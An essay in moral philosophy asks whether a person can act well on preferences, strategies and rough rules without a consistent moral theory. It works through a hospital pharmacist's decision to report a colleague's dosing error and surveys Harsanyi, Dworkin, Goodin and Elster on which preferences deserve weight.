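# Acting well on preferences and strategies without a consistent moral philosophy

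## The position, its terms and what acting well could mean

Ethics, or moral philosophy, is the study of how people should act and live. Much of it is a search for a rule, or a small set of rules, that would determine what is right in any situation and explain why. Philosophers have not agreed on such rules, and most people make most of their decisions without consulting moral philosophy. Some go further and say that they have no moral theory behind how they act and don't need one. They want certain things for themselves and for other people, have ways of getting them, and keep to a few loose rules such as "don't be terrible".

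In *An Amoral Manifesto (Part I)* (2010), Joel Marks told readers of his magazine column that he had given up morality altogether, after ten years of defending a particular moral theory there. He remained a vegetarian, but now because he wanted animals not to suffer or die for purposes he considered trivial. He also kept telling the truth, partly because a reputation for honesty makes a person more attractive to deal with. In *Beyond the Surf and Spray*, he replaces the question "How ought one to live?", which already contains a moral word, with "How shall I live?", and answers that one should act on one's considered desires. Joe Carlsmith, in *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, presents a similar thought as a challenge to philosophers. The search for general principles sometimes leads to strange and uncomfortable places, and a person who believes in no objective moral truth seems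 free to stop when it does.

Other writers have approached this position in different ways. The blogger Scott Alexander refuses to play what he calls the philosophy game, the economist Robin Hanson defends doing what one wants, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett has written about moral first aid for people who must decide before they have finished thinking.

Suppose Ana, a hospital pharmacist, finds that her colleague Ben sent a ward tablets of twice the prescribed strength. A nurse noticed and sent them back before any patient took one. Ben is mortified and hopes the matter will end there. Ana has to decide whether to file a report.

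She asks herself what she wants. She hopes that no patient gets the wrong tablets next time, that Ben keeps his job and his confidence, that her colleagues go on trusting her, and that she gets home by six. She knows that error reports go to a team that looks for causes, and that somebody else could easily make the same mistake because the two strengths of this drug sit side by side in nearly identical boxes. She usually speaks to people directly before she speaks to anyone else about them, and this has served her well. She would also think it terrible to keep quiet about something that could kill a stranger in order to spare a friend an awkward week. So she decides to report the error, without ever asking what makes an action right. She tells Ben first, offers to write the form with him, and describes the boxes in its first line. She gets home at seven, an hour later than she wanted.

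A preference is a disposition to choose or favour one thing over another. It can concern how others fare, so Ana's wish that Ben keep his nerve is as much a preference as her wish to be home by six. A strategy is a regular way of acting that someone adopts because it tends to bring about what they prefer, like Ana's habit of going to the person first. "Don't be terrible" is a rough rule, a short and vague guide to action with no stated theory behind it. When Ana put all this together and decided, she used ordinary judgement, relying on experience, feeling and common sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) quotes the logician Richard Whately's old definition of common sense as "an exercise of the judgment unaided by any Art or system of rules", which fits what Ana did.

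### What Ana does without

A moral theory is a set of general principles that its holders hope will determine what is right in every case and explain why. The explanation matters as much as the answer. Ana might learn what to do from a list of prohibitions on the pharmacy wall, but not what the prohibitions have in common or what to do when two of them conflict.

Classical utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, with everyone's happiness counting equally. A utilitarian in Ana's place would compare how reporting and staying silent would affect the patients, Ben and herself, and choose the one she expected to produce more happiness overall.

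Kantian ethics, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, holds that some principles bind everyone, whatever they want. One of these principles forbids treating people merely as means to one's own ends. A Kantian would ask whether staying silent treats the patients that way, and if it did, she would report regardless of the totals.

Virtue ethicists start from character and ask what someone with virtues such as courage and compassion would do. They would care about the disposition that led Ana to file her report, and would think less of the report if she filed it out of spite.

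Holders of each of the three theories would probably want Ana to do roughly what she did. Such agreement is common in everyday cases, which is one reason people can go for years without noticing whether they have a theory. It also makes Ana's good afternoon weak evidence for her method.

*What is Metaethics?*, a 2011 post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, uses a common division of ethics into three parts. Applied ethics concerns concrete questions, such as when lying is acceptable. Normative ethics concerns which principles one should use to answer them. Metaethics concerns what moral language means and whether there are moral facts at all. Ana answered an applied question without addressing the normative or metaethical ones.

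Moral realism is the metaethical view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone wants or thinks, and moral anti-realism is its denial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* distinguishes three forms of the denial:

- Noncognitivists think that moral judgements do not aim at truth, so that "stealing is wrong" is closer to saying "stealing!" in a disapproving tone.
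- Error theorists think that moral judgements do aim at truth and always miss, as an atheist thinks that claims about God's love miss. Marks belongs here.
- Non-objectivists think that moral facts exist but depend on us. That a diamond is carbon does not depend on what anyone thinks of it, whereas its price of $1,000 does, and on this view wrongness is more like the price.

Non-objectivists, the last kind of anti-realist, can consistently claim to know that stealing is wrong, just as one can know what a diamond costs. Anti-realism alone therefore does not require giving up moral knowledge or moral theory.

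### What goes missing if one speaks only of preferences

The comments under *What is Metaethics?* contain a long argument on this point. One commenter saw a world of agents trying to fulfil their preferences, and understood "right" and "wrong" as long as the words meant something like "what I prefer" or "what most people around here prefer". The words seemed to this commenter to refer to nothing if they didn't refer to anyone's preferences. Another asked what is missing if one disregards moral philosophy and discusses right and wrong in terms of preferences.

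One reply was that the sceptics had misunderstood the purpose of morality, which is more to guide how people judge others than to guide their own conduct. On this view, morality teaches people when to punish and reward, and when to expect punishment and reward. The sceptics asked what standard people would use to judge others, if not their own values. A defender of morality proposed a code that is a fair bargain and also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other code could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. The first commenter accepted that such a code might exist, but saw no reason for anyone to follow it unless it served their own values.

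Ben needs to know in advance what his colleagues will hold against him. He can learn this from shared standards of praise and blame, but not from a private list of Ana's preferences. However, people can agree on such standards because each of them benefits, which makes the standards a kind of joint strategy. The reply does not show that they need a moral theory to reach this agreement.

The other reply was that one loses the means of talking with people who hold moral theories and do not see how preferences are relevant. As a test, the questioner asked whose preferences the sentence "It is morally wrong for Alice to lie to Bob" is about, if it is about preferences: Alice's, Bob's, the speaker's or everybody's. The answer was that the speaker wants to influence Alice and Bob, and presents this wish as an appeal to some higher authority. Telling Bob that it is wrong to strangle Alice may sway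 him through his fear of guilt, when "I don't want you to" would not. The questioner objected that this dismisses moral talk without explaining why people use moral arguments in some cases and other means of influence in others. The response was roughly "culture and upbringing", which is true of most human habits and does not explain this one in particular.

Marks has a partial remedy. He can still say "vivisection is wrong according to morality as I conceive it", just as someone can describe unicorns correctly without believing in them. He can also argue from the other person's premises. If someone defends meat-eating because it produces the greatest good of the greatest number, he points out that the animals count too. He admits that talking this way can mislead. If he says "if anything is wrong, vivisection is", his listeners will hear emphasis, while he means the "if" literally. The amoralist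 must therefore either explain his metaethics each time or let people misunderstand him.

In a later piece, *Moving past morality*, Marks treats the loss of moral talk as a gain. He describes someone who is upset by a friend's behavior and, not content to say so, insists that the friend has behaved badly in some objective sense. He thinks people would avoid a good deal of strife if they stopped taking that second step. He may be right, though people can also quarrel over hurt feelings without making any claim about objective morality. In the manifesto, Marks had already conceded that whether the world would be better without morality is an empirical question, and he wondered whether he believed it would be or merely hoped so.

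### Three claims that people run together

People who decline to adopt a moral theory tend to give several reasons at once. They may mean that no moral theory is true, that one could well be true but nobody needs it to act well, or that nobody's moral theory is in fact consistent, so people who profess one are no better placed than those who don't. Any one of these claims could be true even if the other two are false.

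Marks believes that no moral theory is true, but he has no complaint about the consistency of the one he left. He still thinks Kant correctly described what morality would be if there were any. Even if no theory is true, it doesn't follow that people can do without one. Someone could think every moral theory is a fiction and also think that people behave worse under temptation without one, much as some unbelievers have thought religion useful.

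One can also reach this claim without being an anti-realist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Annette Baier held that norms in the form of virtues may be imprecise by nature and impossible to rank, so no system of rules could capture morality. She was one of the "anti-theorists" who attacked systematic ethics in the 1980s. A person can accept her view and still believe that cruelty is really wrong.

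Some philosophers who firmly believe that one moral theory is true also hold that nobody needs a theory to act well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Railton holds that an act's actual consequences make it right or wrong, and that a person can live by this view without becoming estranged from those she loves. Her reasons can guide her without her thinking about them as she deliberates. Nomy Arpaly argues that someone can respond to the right reasons without being able to say what they are. The encyclopedia compares such a person to people who argue well and spot bad arguments without knowing any rules of inference.

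These defences show only that Ana need not state a theory, or think of one, while she decides about Ben. On Railton's account, a theory still determines whether she decided rightly, just as logic still applies to a good arguer who ignores logic textbooks. Stanley Clarke goes further in *Anti-theory in Ethics* and maintains that people's moral choices come from personal standards that vary with context and culture, not from any theory. He is describing how people choose, which leaves open whether they choose well.

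The usual evidence that we lack a consistent moral philosophy is that ordinary moral opinion is, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "a bit of a mess". The encyclopedia's example is two cases from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. A surgeon could save five patients by killing one healthy man and transplanting his organs, and most people think he must not. The driver of a runaway trolley could save five people on the track by steering onto a spur where one person stands, and most people think he may, or even should. In both cases one person dies and five live. But these conflicting verdicts don't show that a consistent theory is impossible, and philosophers who build moral theories cite this sort of tension as their reason for doing so. Someone could therefore accept that nobody has yet managed a consistent moral outlook and still hold that a true theory exists and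 that we badly need it.

*Two arguments for not thinking about ethics (too much)* offers a reason to expect that attempts to find a consistent moral philosophy will keep failing. Much of our moral judgement comes from parts of the mind that we cannot inspect, so any theory we put into words will leave some of it out. This is a good argument that stated theories are incomplete, but not that they are inconsistent, since a theory can omit a great deal without contradicting itself. Simple utilitarianism looks consistent enough, and critics mostly object to what it requires. Inconsistency is far more plausible in the people who hold theories, given all their other convictions, than in the theories themselves.

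Ana's way of deciding depends on the second claim. Even if she became convinced that no theory is true, she would still have to decide what to do about the tablets, and learning that other people's theories are inconsistent would not help her decide. If she can act well without a theory, she can leave both of those disputes to others. Whether she can depends on what "acting well" means, and she cannot simply take that meaning from a theory she has declined.

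### Three standards for acting well

The standard closest to the position is the agent's own preferences. Ana acts well if what she does brings about what she, on balance, prefers. She can still act badly by this standard. She could keep quiet because she wrongly believes that a report would get Ben fired, or act on her wish to be home by six when she cares far more about something else. Marks allows for such mistakes by speaking of *considered* desires. But the standard gives no grounds for criticizing a pharmacist who cares only about her evening and gets it by saying nothing. A commenter in the LessWrong thread asked why someone who satisfied all his preferences while constantly doing wrong should mind. One answer was that society would probably punish him, which again appeals to his preferences.

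One can instead judge an act by the interests of those it affects, meaning whatever makes their lives go better or worse, whether or not the agent cares about them. The pharmacist who thinks only of her evening fails this test because she puts patients at risk. Most people probably have this standard in mind when they call someone decent, and the meat-eater who forgot the animals was already trying to apply it. It is less neutral than it sounds, because somebody has to decide who counts as affected and how much weight each gets. Ana can adopt it because she cares about patients, but she cannot claim that a colleague who does not care has made a mistake by his own standards.

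The remaining standard is what better-informed people would later say. Marks writes that until a few years before his manifesto he knew nothing of the horrors of factory farming. His earlier meals satisfied his preferences at the time, but he now looks back with dismay on the practice behind them. This standard can reveal errors that neither the agent nor anyone around her could see at the time. We should therefore keep it separate from blame, because even if people later judge that Ana chose badly, she need not have been at fault, given what she knew that afternoon.

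Information does not always produce agreement. Marks imagines someone who knows as much about factory farms as he does and still loves meat more than animals, and he concedes that further discussion with her might be pointless. Later generations won't necessarily be better judges, because they may care less about strangers even if they know more about drugs.

The three standards can give different answers about the same act. Suppose that Ana had kept quiet and that, by luck, nobody ever confused the boxes again. She would have had everything she wanted: Ben in his job, the patients unharmed and dinner at six. The outcome would have harmed nobody's interests, although she would have left patients exposed to a danger she could have reduced. People who later studied how often staff confuse look-alike boxes might well say that she had risked strangers' lives and been lucky.

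## Deciding which preferences count

Ana weighed only a few of her preferences before she reported the tablets. That afternoon she also wanted a cup of tea, had wanted for years to retrain as a teacher, and wished she cared less about what her colleagues thought of her. Perhaps she was a little pleased to see Ben, who is usually so sure of himself, in trouble. Someone who decides by her preferences has to leave most of them out, so she needs some way of choosing which ones count.

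### Why the list has no end

A preference favours one thing over another, so each new option adds a comparison with every existing one. Ten options make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. A preference can be as brief as a craving for a cigarette or last long enough to shape forty years of work. It can also concern things a person will never experience. A man can want his sister not to suffer even if he will never hear about it, and he can want things for strangers too. He can also have preferences about his own preferences, such as wanting to want cigarettes less.

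Ben and each patient on the ward have as many preferences as Ana. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006), the essayist Brian Tomasik adds animals to the list of those with preferences, because a mouse in pain wants the pain to stop even though it cannot say so. He also asks whether a thermostat prefers the temperature it is set to. He would give any such preference almost no weight, and would rather thwart ten million thermostats than let one mouse shiver for thirty seconds. If people who might exist but never will are also included, the list becomes infinite.

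Philosophers and economists have proposed several filters for this list, designed for different purposes. A filter may pick out the preferences whose satisfaction is good for the person who has them, or the preferences that a government should include when it adds up everyone's. Ana has to decide what to do herself, so a filter that works well for a government may be useless to her.

### What people would want if they knew more

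*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) describes Ahmed, who wants to catch the seven o'clock train but otherwise likes to stay at home as long as he can. He prefers leaving at six to leaving at half past six because he doesn't realize that leaving at half past six would also get him there in time. An informed preference is what a person would prefer with full information and clear thinking, so Ahmed's informed preference is to leave at half past six.

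In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi builds this into a general rule. A person's manifest preferences are the ones his behaviour shows, including those that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. His true preferences are the ones he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and was in the best state of mind for making a rational choice. Harsanyi would count only the true ones. He wanted to protect preference autonomy, his term for the principle that a person's own wants are the final measure of what is good or bad for him. On this view, people can still want what is bad for them, but only in the sense that the want conflicts with a deeper one.

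Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive if a person repeatedly and vividly confronted the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. These tests can give different results because knowledge removes some needs. A traveller who knew everything about a city would not want a map, but he would want his uninformed self to buy one.

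The test helps less when someone is well informed but wants something odd. Greaves and Lederman mention a life spent counting blades of grass. If the man who counts them knows exactly what he is missing and carries on, his preference passes. One could add that no rational person would want such a life. But then, as Greaves and Lederman point out, a prior view about which lives are worthwhile decides which preferences count, and the theory is no longer really about preferences. The grass-counter doesn't bother Carlsmith much, since people like all sorts of things and some human pleasures would look silly to an alien.

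A torturer who knows precisely how much his victim suffers is a harder case. More information might change his mind, but he might also enjoy knowing about the suffering. Harsanyi accepted that an antisocial preference could be someone's true preference, so he added a separate rule to exclude such preferences.

A person's informed preferences may also aim at something other than her own good. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, asks readers whether they would rather save 10,000 acres of rain forest or get an important boost to their careers. Someone fully informed can choose the forest and still think the boost would have been better for her. If her life goes best when she gets whatever she prefers on reflection, then no choice she makes on reflection can sacrifice her own good. But if we leave the forest out of her good, we leave out something she cares about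 more than her career. Ana can ignore this problem when she decides for herself, because she can simply want the forest, but it is pressing for anyone who tries to act for her sake.

### Wanting to want

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a drug addict who hates his addiction. The addict wants the drug, but he also wants that desire not to move him. Frankfurt called the desire for the drug first-order and the desire about that desire second-order. He was trying to explain what makes someone a person with a free will. Others have drawn a practical test from his idea. They count the preferences that a person endorses on reflection and set aside those she wishes she didn't have.

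This gives the right answer for the addict, since Tomasik expects that most people who crave something without liking it would prefer to lose the craving. It also gives the right answer for a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling. He may want food very badly by the tenth day, but he doesn't want to act on his hunger, so a friend who sneaked him food would not be helping him.

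Consider a man who was brought up to feel that love between men is shameful. He loves a man and wishes he didn't. The endorsement test discounts his love in favor of his shame. More information might help if the shame rests on a false belief, such as that men cannot be happy together. But the shame may not rest on any belief, and then he could learn every relevant fact and still wish his love away.

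In *Laundering preferences*, the political theorist Robert Goodin (1995) considers the objection that if preferences differ only in strength, a weak wish about a desire (a second-order preference) should not override a strong desire. He answers by appealing to people's self-image and self-respect. That fits the addict, who thinks less of himself each time he gives in, but the man in love might gain self-respect by giving up the wish to be different. One can ask him whether he endorses that wish, and then whether he endorses his answer. People generally stop asking when they get tired or when the answers stop changing, and neither guarantees that they have reached what they care about most.

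### Malice, envy and sadism

An antisocial preference is a preference for others to be harmed that comes from malice, envy or sadism. Harsanyi excludes such preferences completely, however well informed they are, because he thinks our moral commitments to other people rest on goodwill and sympathy. Goodwill towards one person cannot oblige me to help him hurt another out of spite. On his account, the spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, with only the hostile part of his personality excluded.

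A case from the economist Amartya Sen, retold in the law professor Howard Chang's *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), shows what the exclusion achieves. In one society, the government takes some wealth from a rich person and gives it to a poor one. In the other, it lets the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. Suppose that in both societies the poor person gains 5 and the rich person loses 3. The totals are identical, so anyone who looks only at totals must call the two societies equally good. Harsanyi's rule excludes the torturer's gain of 5 and counts only the victim's loss of 3.

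The philosopher J. J. C. Smart disagreed with Harsanyi, holding that no pleasure is bad in itself and that sadism repels us because the sadists we know of always do harm. R. M. Hare, another utilitarian, thought that critics relied on far-fetched cases. He said a Nazi's hatred would have to be absurdly intense for his wish to be rid of Jews to outweigh what they would suffer. Chang answers that the hatred need not be intense, because one can raise the number of people who hate and lower the number of victims. This seems right, and there have been enough large majorities and small minorities in history to make the case less far-fetched than Hare thought.

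Harsanyi's rule is still rough. His list of antisocial feelings includes resentment, and a woman whose employer cheated her of her wages may resent him and want him punished. Her wish involves ill will, but most people would also see a fair complaint in it. The rule also misses people who do harm without malice. A man may sincerely believe that it is immoral for women to do certain jobs, while thinking them worth as much as men and wishing them well. His motives would give Harsanyi no reason to exclude his wish to keep women out of those jobs, even though that wish could stop Ana from working in the hospital pharmacy.

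The rule does help her with Ben. If she notices some pleasure at his trouble, she can leave it out and see whether the other considerations still favour a report. She can check this by asking what she would do if a colleague she adored had sent up the same tablets.

### Wishes about what other people get

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued instead that when a government adds up preferences, it should include personal ones and ignore external ones. According to the Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's *Preference*, he called my preference personal if it is about what I do or get, and external if about what other people do or get.

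Suppose the hospital has one place on a training course. The place is worth 10 to Ann, a technician, and 8 to Ben. Carl has no use for the course, but he dislikes people like Ann, so he wants Ben to get the place, and that preference counts for 3. If the hospital adds up all these preferences, Ben wins by 11 to 10, but if it leaves out Carl's, Ann wins by 10 to 8.

With Carl included, Ann loses a place that she wants more than Ben does, because a bystander dislikes her kind. Dworkin called this double counting, because Ben's claim to the place enters the sum once through Ben and again through Carl. The hospital cannot solve the problem by giving Carl's wish a small weight. At a tenth of its strength, the wish would count 0.3, and seven such wishes would again give Ben the place, by 10.1 to 10. As with Hare's Nazis, if these wishes have any weight above zero, enough of them can outweigh Ann's.

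The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that leaving out Carl's wish looks more like undercounting. Carl has one wish about the course, and the hospital would count it only once. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting persuades only those who already think the wish should not count. Dworkin later said he had meant "double counting" only as a summary of his argument.

Dworkin's underlying argument was that adding up preferences is attractive because it treats everyone's wishes as equally important. A Nazi who wants Jews to have less because they are Jews denies this equality, so someone who believes in it cannot treat his wish as just another taste. Chang finds no strict contradiction here, because one can think a view false and still count the wishes of those who hold it. But an official who did so would become a kind of pollster, and would sometimes make people worse off to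 carry out opinions he considers baseless. Dworkin's argument also excludes many other wishes, including those of people with decent but non-utilitarian political views.

Ben's mother could take Carl's place in the example. She has nothing against Ann but wants her son to get the course. If her wish counts 3, Ben again wins by 11 to 10. Dworkin's filter discards her wish, as it did Carl's, but a rule against malice would keep it. Harsanyi originally included concern for family and friends among the personal preferences he wanted to count, though according to Chang he later accepted Dworkin's view.

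The hospital can defend discarding the mother's wish, because otherwise the place could go to whichever patient had the more devoted relatives, and Ann might have none. The same filter would be absurd for personal decisions. A mother deciding how to spend her own savings would have to ignore her wish that her son do well, which may be what she wants most, and Ana would have to ignore her wish that no patient come to harm. Dworkin's filter is for officials who divide things among people with competing claims. An individual who applies it to her own life will discard most of her decent preferences along with her spiteful ones.

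Even officials would have trouble separating personal preferences from external ones. If Ben gets the course, his mother benefits too, because she can stop worrying about him. The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy mentions critics who doubt that anyone can draw the line clearly. Dworkin also wanted to leave out personal preferences that depend on external ones, such as wanting less of a good so that others can have more. Chang observes that a planner who ignored this wish would have a reason to push someone who has it to consume more, for the sake of a welfare he doesn't want. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell imagined an opera singer who wouldn't perform for the money alone but does because she also likes to please an audience. If her wish to please them doesn't count, she shouldn't perform.

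Chang's own proposal avoids these results. He would respect people's moral and altruistic wishes about how they live their own lives, but ignore such wishes when people try to impose them on others. For example, he would respect the ascetic's wish to live on very little but ignore his wishes about what his neighbour eats.

### Preferences that people have cut to fit

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster explained adaptive preferences, which people form because better options are closed to them. He used the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox doesn't notice its preference changing, unlike someone who deliberately trains himself to want less. Elster also distinguished adaptive preferences from those formed by learning. Someone who has lived in both the town and the country, and has learned to prefer the country, will still prefer it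 if he has to move back to town. If his preference changes every time he moves, he is probably just adapting to wherever he lives.

Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and the position of women. A person who has been poor or subordinate for a long time may teach herself to want little, because wanting more would only hurt. A government that judged her life by whether her wants were satisfied would then think she was doing fairly well. Sen and Nussbaum concluded that we should also look at what people are able to do and be, whether or not they complain.

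If a woman's parents kept her out of school and she now says that she never wanted to read, her contentment is a poor reason for the town to refuse her an evening class. The town can discount her preference without forcing her to attend. It can offer the class and let her decide, and her decision will then be better evidence of what she wants.

The history of a preference can also mislead us. A man who loved cycling loses the use of his legs and, over some years, becomes absorbed in chess. He says he would not swap his present life for the old one. He formed this preference because another option was closed, so it is suspect by Elster's definition, but it would be insulting to tell him that he doesn't really mean it. Most people's attachments have a similar history. They love the town they happened to grow up in and the partner who happened to accept them. Asking what someone would choose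 if the old option opened again is a better test than asking where the preference came from, though it can also leave us unsure. If the woman is seventy and declines the class, even she may not know whether her life is full without it or she has learned too well not to hope.

### Goodin's laundry

Goodin asks whether we can exclude vile preferences by appealing only to what people prefer. He calls this laundering. The usual protection against vile preferences is a system of rights, which rules out certain outcomes however many people want them. If people want to expel a minority, a right blocks the expulsion but still lets their wish enter the calculation, whereas laundering leaves the wish out. Goodin thinks laundering is more respectful, because a government that weighs the pleasure of humiliating someone has already insulted that person, even if other considerations outweigh the pleasure.

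He offers five reasons why a person's own preferences might support ignoring some of them. One is that people's choices are poor evidence of what they prefer, since they often choose without knowing the alternatives or picturing them clearly. Another is that people may have explicit preferences about their own preferences, like Frankfurt's addict.

Other wishes about wishes are only implicit. Goodin borrows an example from Gerald (not Ronald) Dworkin of a driver who knows the risks of the road but still refuses to fasten his seat belt. Nearly all the driver's plans for the coming years require him to be alive and not badly injured. His stated preference about the belt conflicts with preferences that matter much more to him.

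The two remaining reasons concern life with other people. Neighbours may each agree to give up their wishes about how the others live, provided the others do the same. The decision to add up preferences at all may also limit which ones we can include. Here Goodin relies on Harsanyi, who thought that only sympathy gives us a reason to satisfy other people's preferences, and that sympathy cannot require us to help a sadist.

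Some of these reasons cover more cases than others. The seat-belt argument works because almost everyone's plans need a healthy body. Goodin tries to extend it to the sadist, drawing on the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel's observation that a master gets no real recognition from a slave whom he treats as a thing. Goodin reasons that humiliating a man is more satisfying than kicking a dog only because society grants the man greater dignity. The sadist's own pleasures therefore require public policy to respect human dignity, even though he demands the opposite.

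This argument is ingenious, but I doubt it describes many sadists. A sadist could want society to respect people in general but make an exception for his victims. If he enjoys pain more than humiliation, dignity may not matter to him, and the argument doesn't protect the dog.

Mutual tolerance appeals to people who have something to fear from their neighbours' wishes. Two churches of similar size may both welcome a truce, but a secure majority would be giving up its wish to interfere in return for protection it doesn't need. Goodin allows the agreement to be hypothetical. But if the majority would actually refuse it, we can hardly say that we are ignoring its wish for the sake of its own larger preferences. Bargaining might still work better as a replacement for filtering preferences than as a reason to filter them. Harsanyi's argument from sympathy persuades only people who start from sympathy,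 and that starting point may already be a piece of moral theory. Goodin concedes that we may want to launder preferences more thoroughly than his reasons allow, and that we would then have to appeal to ideals.

Goodin also thinks that people launder their own preferences when they decide things together. Anthropologists who studied village meetings in Thailand found that people often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, and that the community's interests counted for more as the discussion went on. Goodin sees something similar in elections, where one vote is so unlikely to decide the result that self-interest gives people hardly any reason to cast it, so those who vote are mostly taking a moral stand. Voters in the United States have responded more to the national economy than to changes in their own finances, which fits his account. It would also fit more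 selfish voters who think the national figures are better evidence of how well the government will look after them.

Goodin and Ronald Dworkin would exclude opposite parts of a person's preferences. Goodin's voter sets aside her private interests and votes on how society should treat people. Her preferences about that are largely the external preferences that Dworkin wants the government to ignore. A public motive can also be unkind, since Carl could sincerely regard keeping people like Ann in their place as his duty as a citizen.

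### One person, several informed selves

Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams edited the book in which Harsanyi's essay appeared. *Human Welfare*, a review of that book in the London Review of Books, reports that they used the word *idealisation* for replacing people's actual preferences with versions that have had errors or malice removed. Tomasik warns that a person can be idealised in more than one way, and that the results may differ significantly. Giving someone all the facts and enough time may therefore not produce a single answer about what she really wants.

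One reason is the order in which she learns things. She can learn five facts in 120 different orders, and ten facts in more than three and a half million. Usually the order won't matter, but sometimes an early experience changes how she responds to everything that follows. Suppose that Eva knows little about either cooking or farming. If she first spends a week in a slaughterhouse, she may be so disgusted that she never wants meat again, whatever she eats later. If she first spends ten years cooking with her grandmother, the same week may lead her to look for a farm that treats its pigs better. In both cases she can recite the same facts and has reflected carefully, but she wants different things.

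One could object that the disgusted Eva is not fully informed, because she never learned how good ham can taste. But some knowledge can prevent other knowledge. Someone who has tried every way of life can no longer experience what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community and know no other, because she has lost the innocence that is part of that life. An adviser who has to know every life from the inside may therefore be impossible, and Sobel thinks the choice of vantage point causes real difficulties for preference theories of a person's good.

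The state of mind in which a person forms a preference also matters. Harsanyi asks for the one most conducive to rational choice, which suggests calm. Tomasik points out that many people would accept a second of torture in return for an eternity of bliss, and that they might well change their minds during that second. A calm person reasons better but has to imagine what the torture feels like, so it isn't obvious whether they or the person in pain is better informed.

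Greaves and Lederman report that theorists also disagree about whether an idealised person must keep her fundamental values or may change them on reflection. For example, a soldier might value honour above everything now but lose interest in it if he studied history for long enough. His informed preference is to live with honour on the stricter view, but on the looser view it is whatever he would want once he had stopped caring about honour.

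These problems don't affect Ahmed, who will want to leave at half past six however he learns how long it takes to reach the station. The test works when all the reasonable ways of informing a person lead to the same preference, as they do for many everyday mistakes. It fails more often on questions such as whom to marry, what to believe or whether to eat animals, where learning changes the person. Tomasik recommends choosing some plausible procedure and accepting the result, which he thinks is better than not idealising at all. That may be sensible, but whoever chooses the procedure then decides part of the answer.

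### Helping people who want something else

This matters most when we try to help others. Carlsmith describes a dilemma for anyone who wants to be impartially kind but doesn't believe in objective facts about what is good for people. If she gives people what she thinks is good for them, she imposes her will on them to some extent. If she instead gives them whatever they would want after ideal reflection, she may have to do things she finds pointless or horrible.

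He offers himself as an example of the first problem. Someone who wants to benefit him can buy him a ticket for a luxury cruise or raise by 5% the chance that humanity one day creates a utopia he will never see. He would choose the better chance of utopia, and he would be angry if the benefactor bought the ticket for his sake. In another of his cases, a benefactor can give five units of pleasure each to Sally and Bob, or nine to Sally alone. Both want Sally to have the nine. A benefactor who cares about total pleasure would annoy them both by giving them five each, for a total of ten.

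Dworkin's filter would lead to the same unwelcome gift, since Bob's wish for Sally is an external preference. Chang would avoid this by applying rules of fairness only when the person they protect wants to invoke them, and Bob doesn't. Sobel would go further and let each informed person decide which of her concerns receive the weight she is due, so Bob could give all of his weight to Sally. But on its own, this principle would also let Carl use his weight against Ann.

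The other side of Carlsmith's dilemma, counting every preference, becomes harder to accept as the preferences get stranger. He imagines many sadists scattered across the universe who want someone to suffer in a patch of desert they will never see. If there are enough of them and we count every preference, somebody must suffer there. He then replaces the sadists with beings who want the same desert turned into paperclips, against the wishes of one conservationist who likes the sand. The number of beings on each side and the strength of their preferences can be exactly the same in both cases. Carlsmith cares far more about the first case, and he concludes that he doesn't want to satisfy preferences just because someone has them.

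Carlsmith accepts that kindness will always involve some imposition, and he tries to keep it small. In his example, a boy named Billy wants an Xbox, but his grandmother would rather he had a guide to wildflowers. Carlsmith thinks we should lean heavily towards the Xbox.

Billy's grandmother cannot easily solve the problem by asking what a better-informed Billy would want, because the answer depends on which experiences she imagines him having first. If she imagines him spending a summer in the meadows, as a grandmother probably would, he asks for the wildflower guide, but if she imagines a summer of games with his friends, he asks for the Xbox.

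Ana could have reasoned the same way about Ben, who hoped the matter would end with the nurse. She could have told herself that he would be grateful for a report if he were calmer and knew more about look-alike boxes, and perhaps he would. But she would have filed it for the patients' sake even if he never agreed, and telling him so is more honest than claiming to do it for him.

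## Whether sorting preferences already requires a moral theory

Harsanyi excluded malicious preferences because he valued goodwill, and Ronald Dworkin excluded Carl's wish because he believed in equality. A critic can generalize this into an argument against anyone who claims to decide by preferences alone.

Ana cannot act on all her preferences, so she needs a test of which ones deserve weight when she decides. If she uses the test only because she prefers to, she still has to explain why that preference overrules the others. Otherwise, the test applies regardless of what she prefers, and she has accepted a standard for judging preferences that does not come from them, which is already part of a moral theory.

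### Testing the steps

Ana has to leave some preferences out, but she rarely needs to ask which ones deserve weight. Her wish to retrain as a teacher has no bearing on the tablets, and her wish for tea can wait. She needs a test of legitimacy only when a preference bears on the decision and she thinks it shouldn't, like her flicker of pleasure at Ben's trouble. The argument therefore applies to only a few of the preferences on the list, though these include all the vile ones.

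Suppose she ignores that pleasure simply because she wants to be a fair colleague. Why should this want take priority over the other? If the reason is that it is stronger, then anyone whose spite is stronger than their wish to be fair should act on the spite. If the reason is that it is a wish about her other wishes, then a man who loves a man and wishes he didn't should act on his shame. And if she just prefers to give it priority, that preference needs a reason too, and so on without end.

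Ana can reply that one preference can prevail over another without having any authority over it. A smoker who throws away her cigarettes because she wants to see her grandchildren grow up doesn't have to show that this want had authority over her want to smoke. The regress stops when the person acts. Ana's upbringing may explain why one of her wants proved stronger, but she need not claim that it justifies the result. This answer is consistent, and it may be enough for a person making her own decisions. But a colleague in whom spite wins can give the same account of himself. Ana can oppose him and try to change what he wants, but she cannot tell him that he has misjudged which of his wants count, because preferences alone don't support that claim. Marks, the former moralist, accepts that loss.

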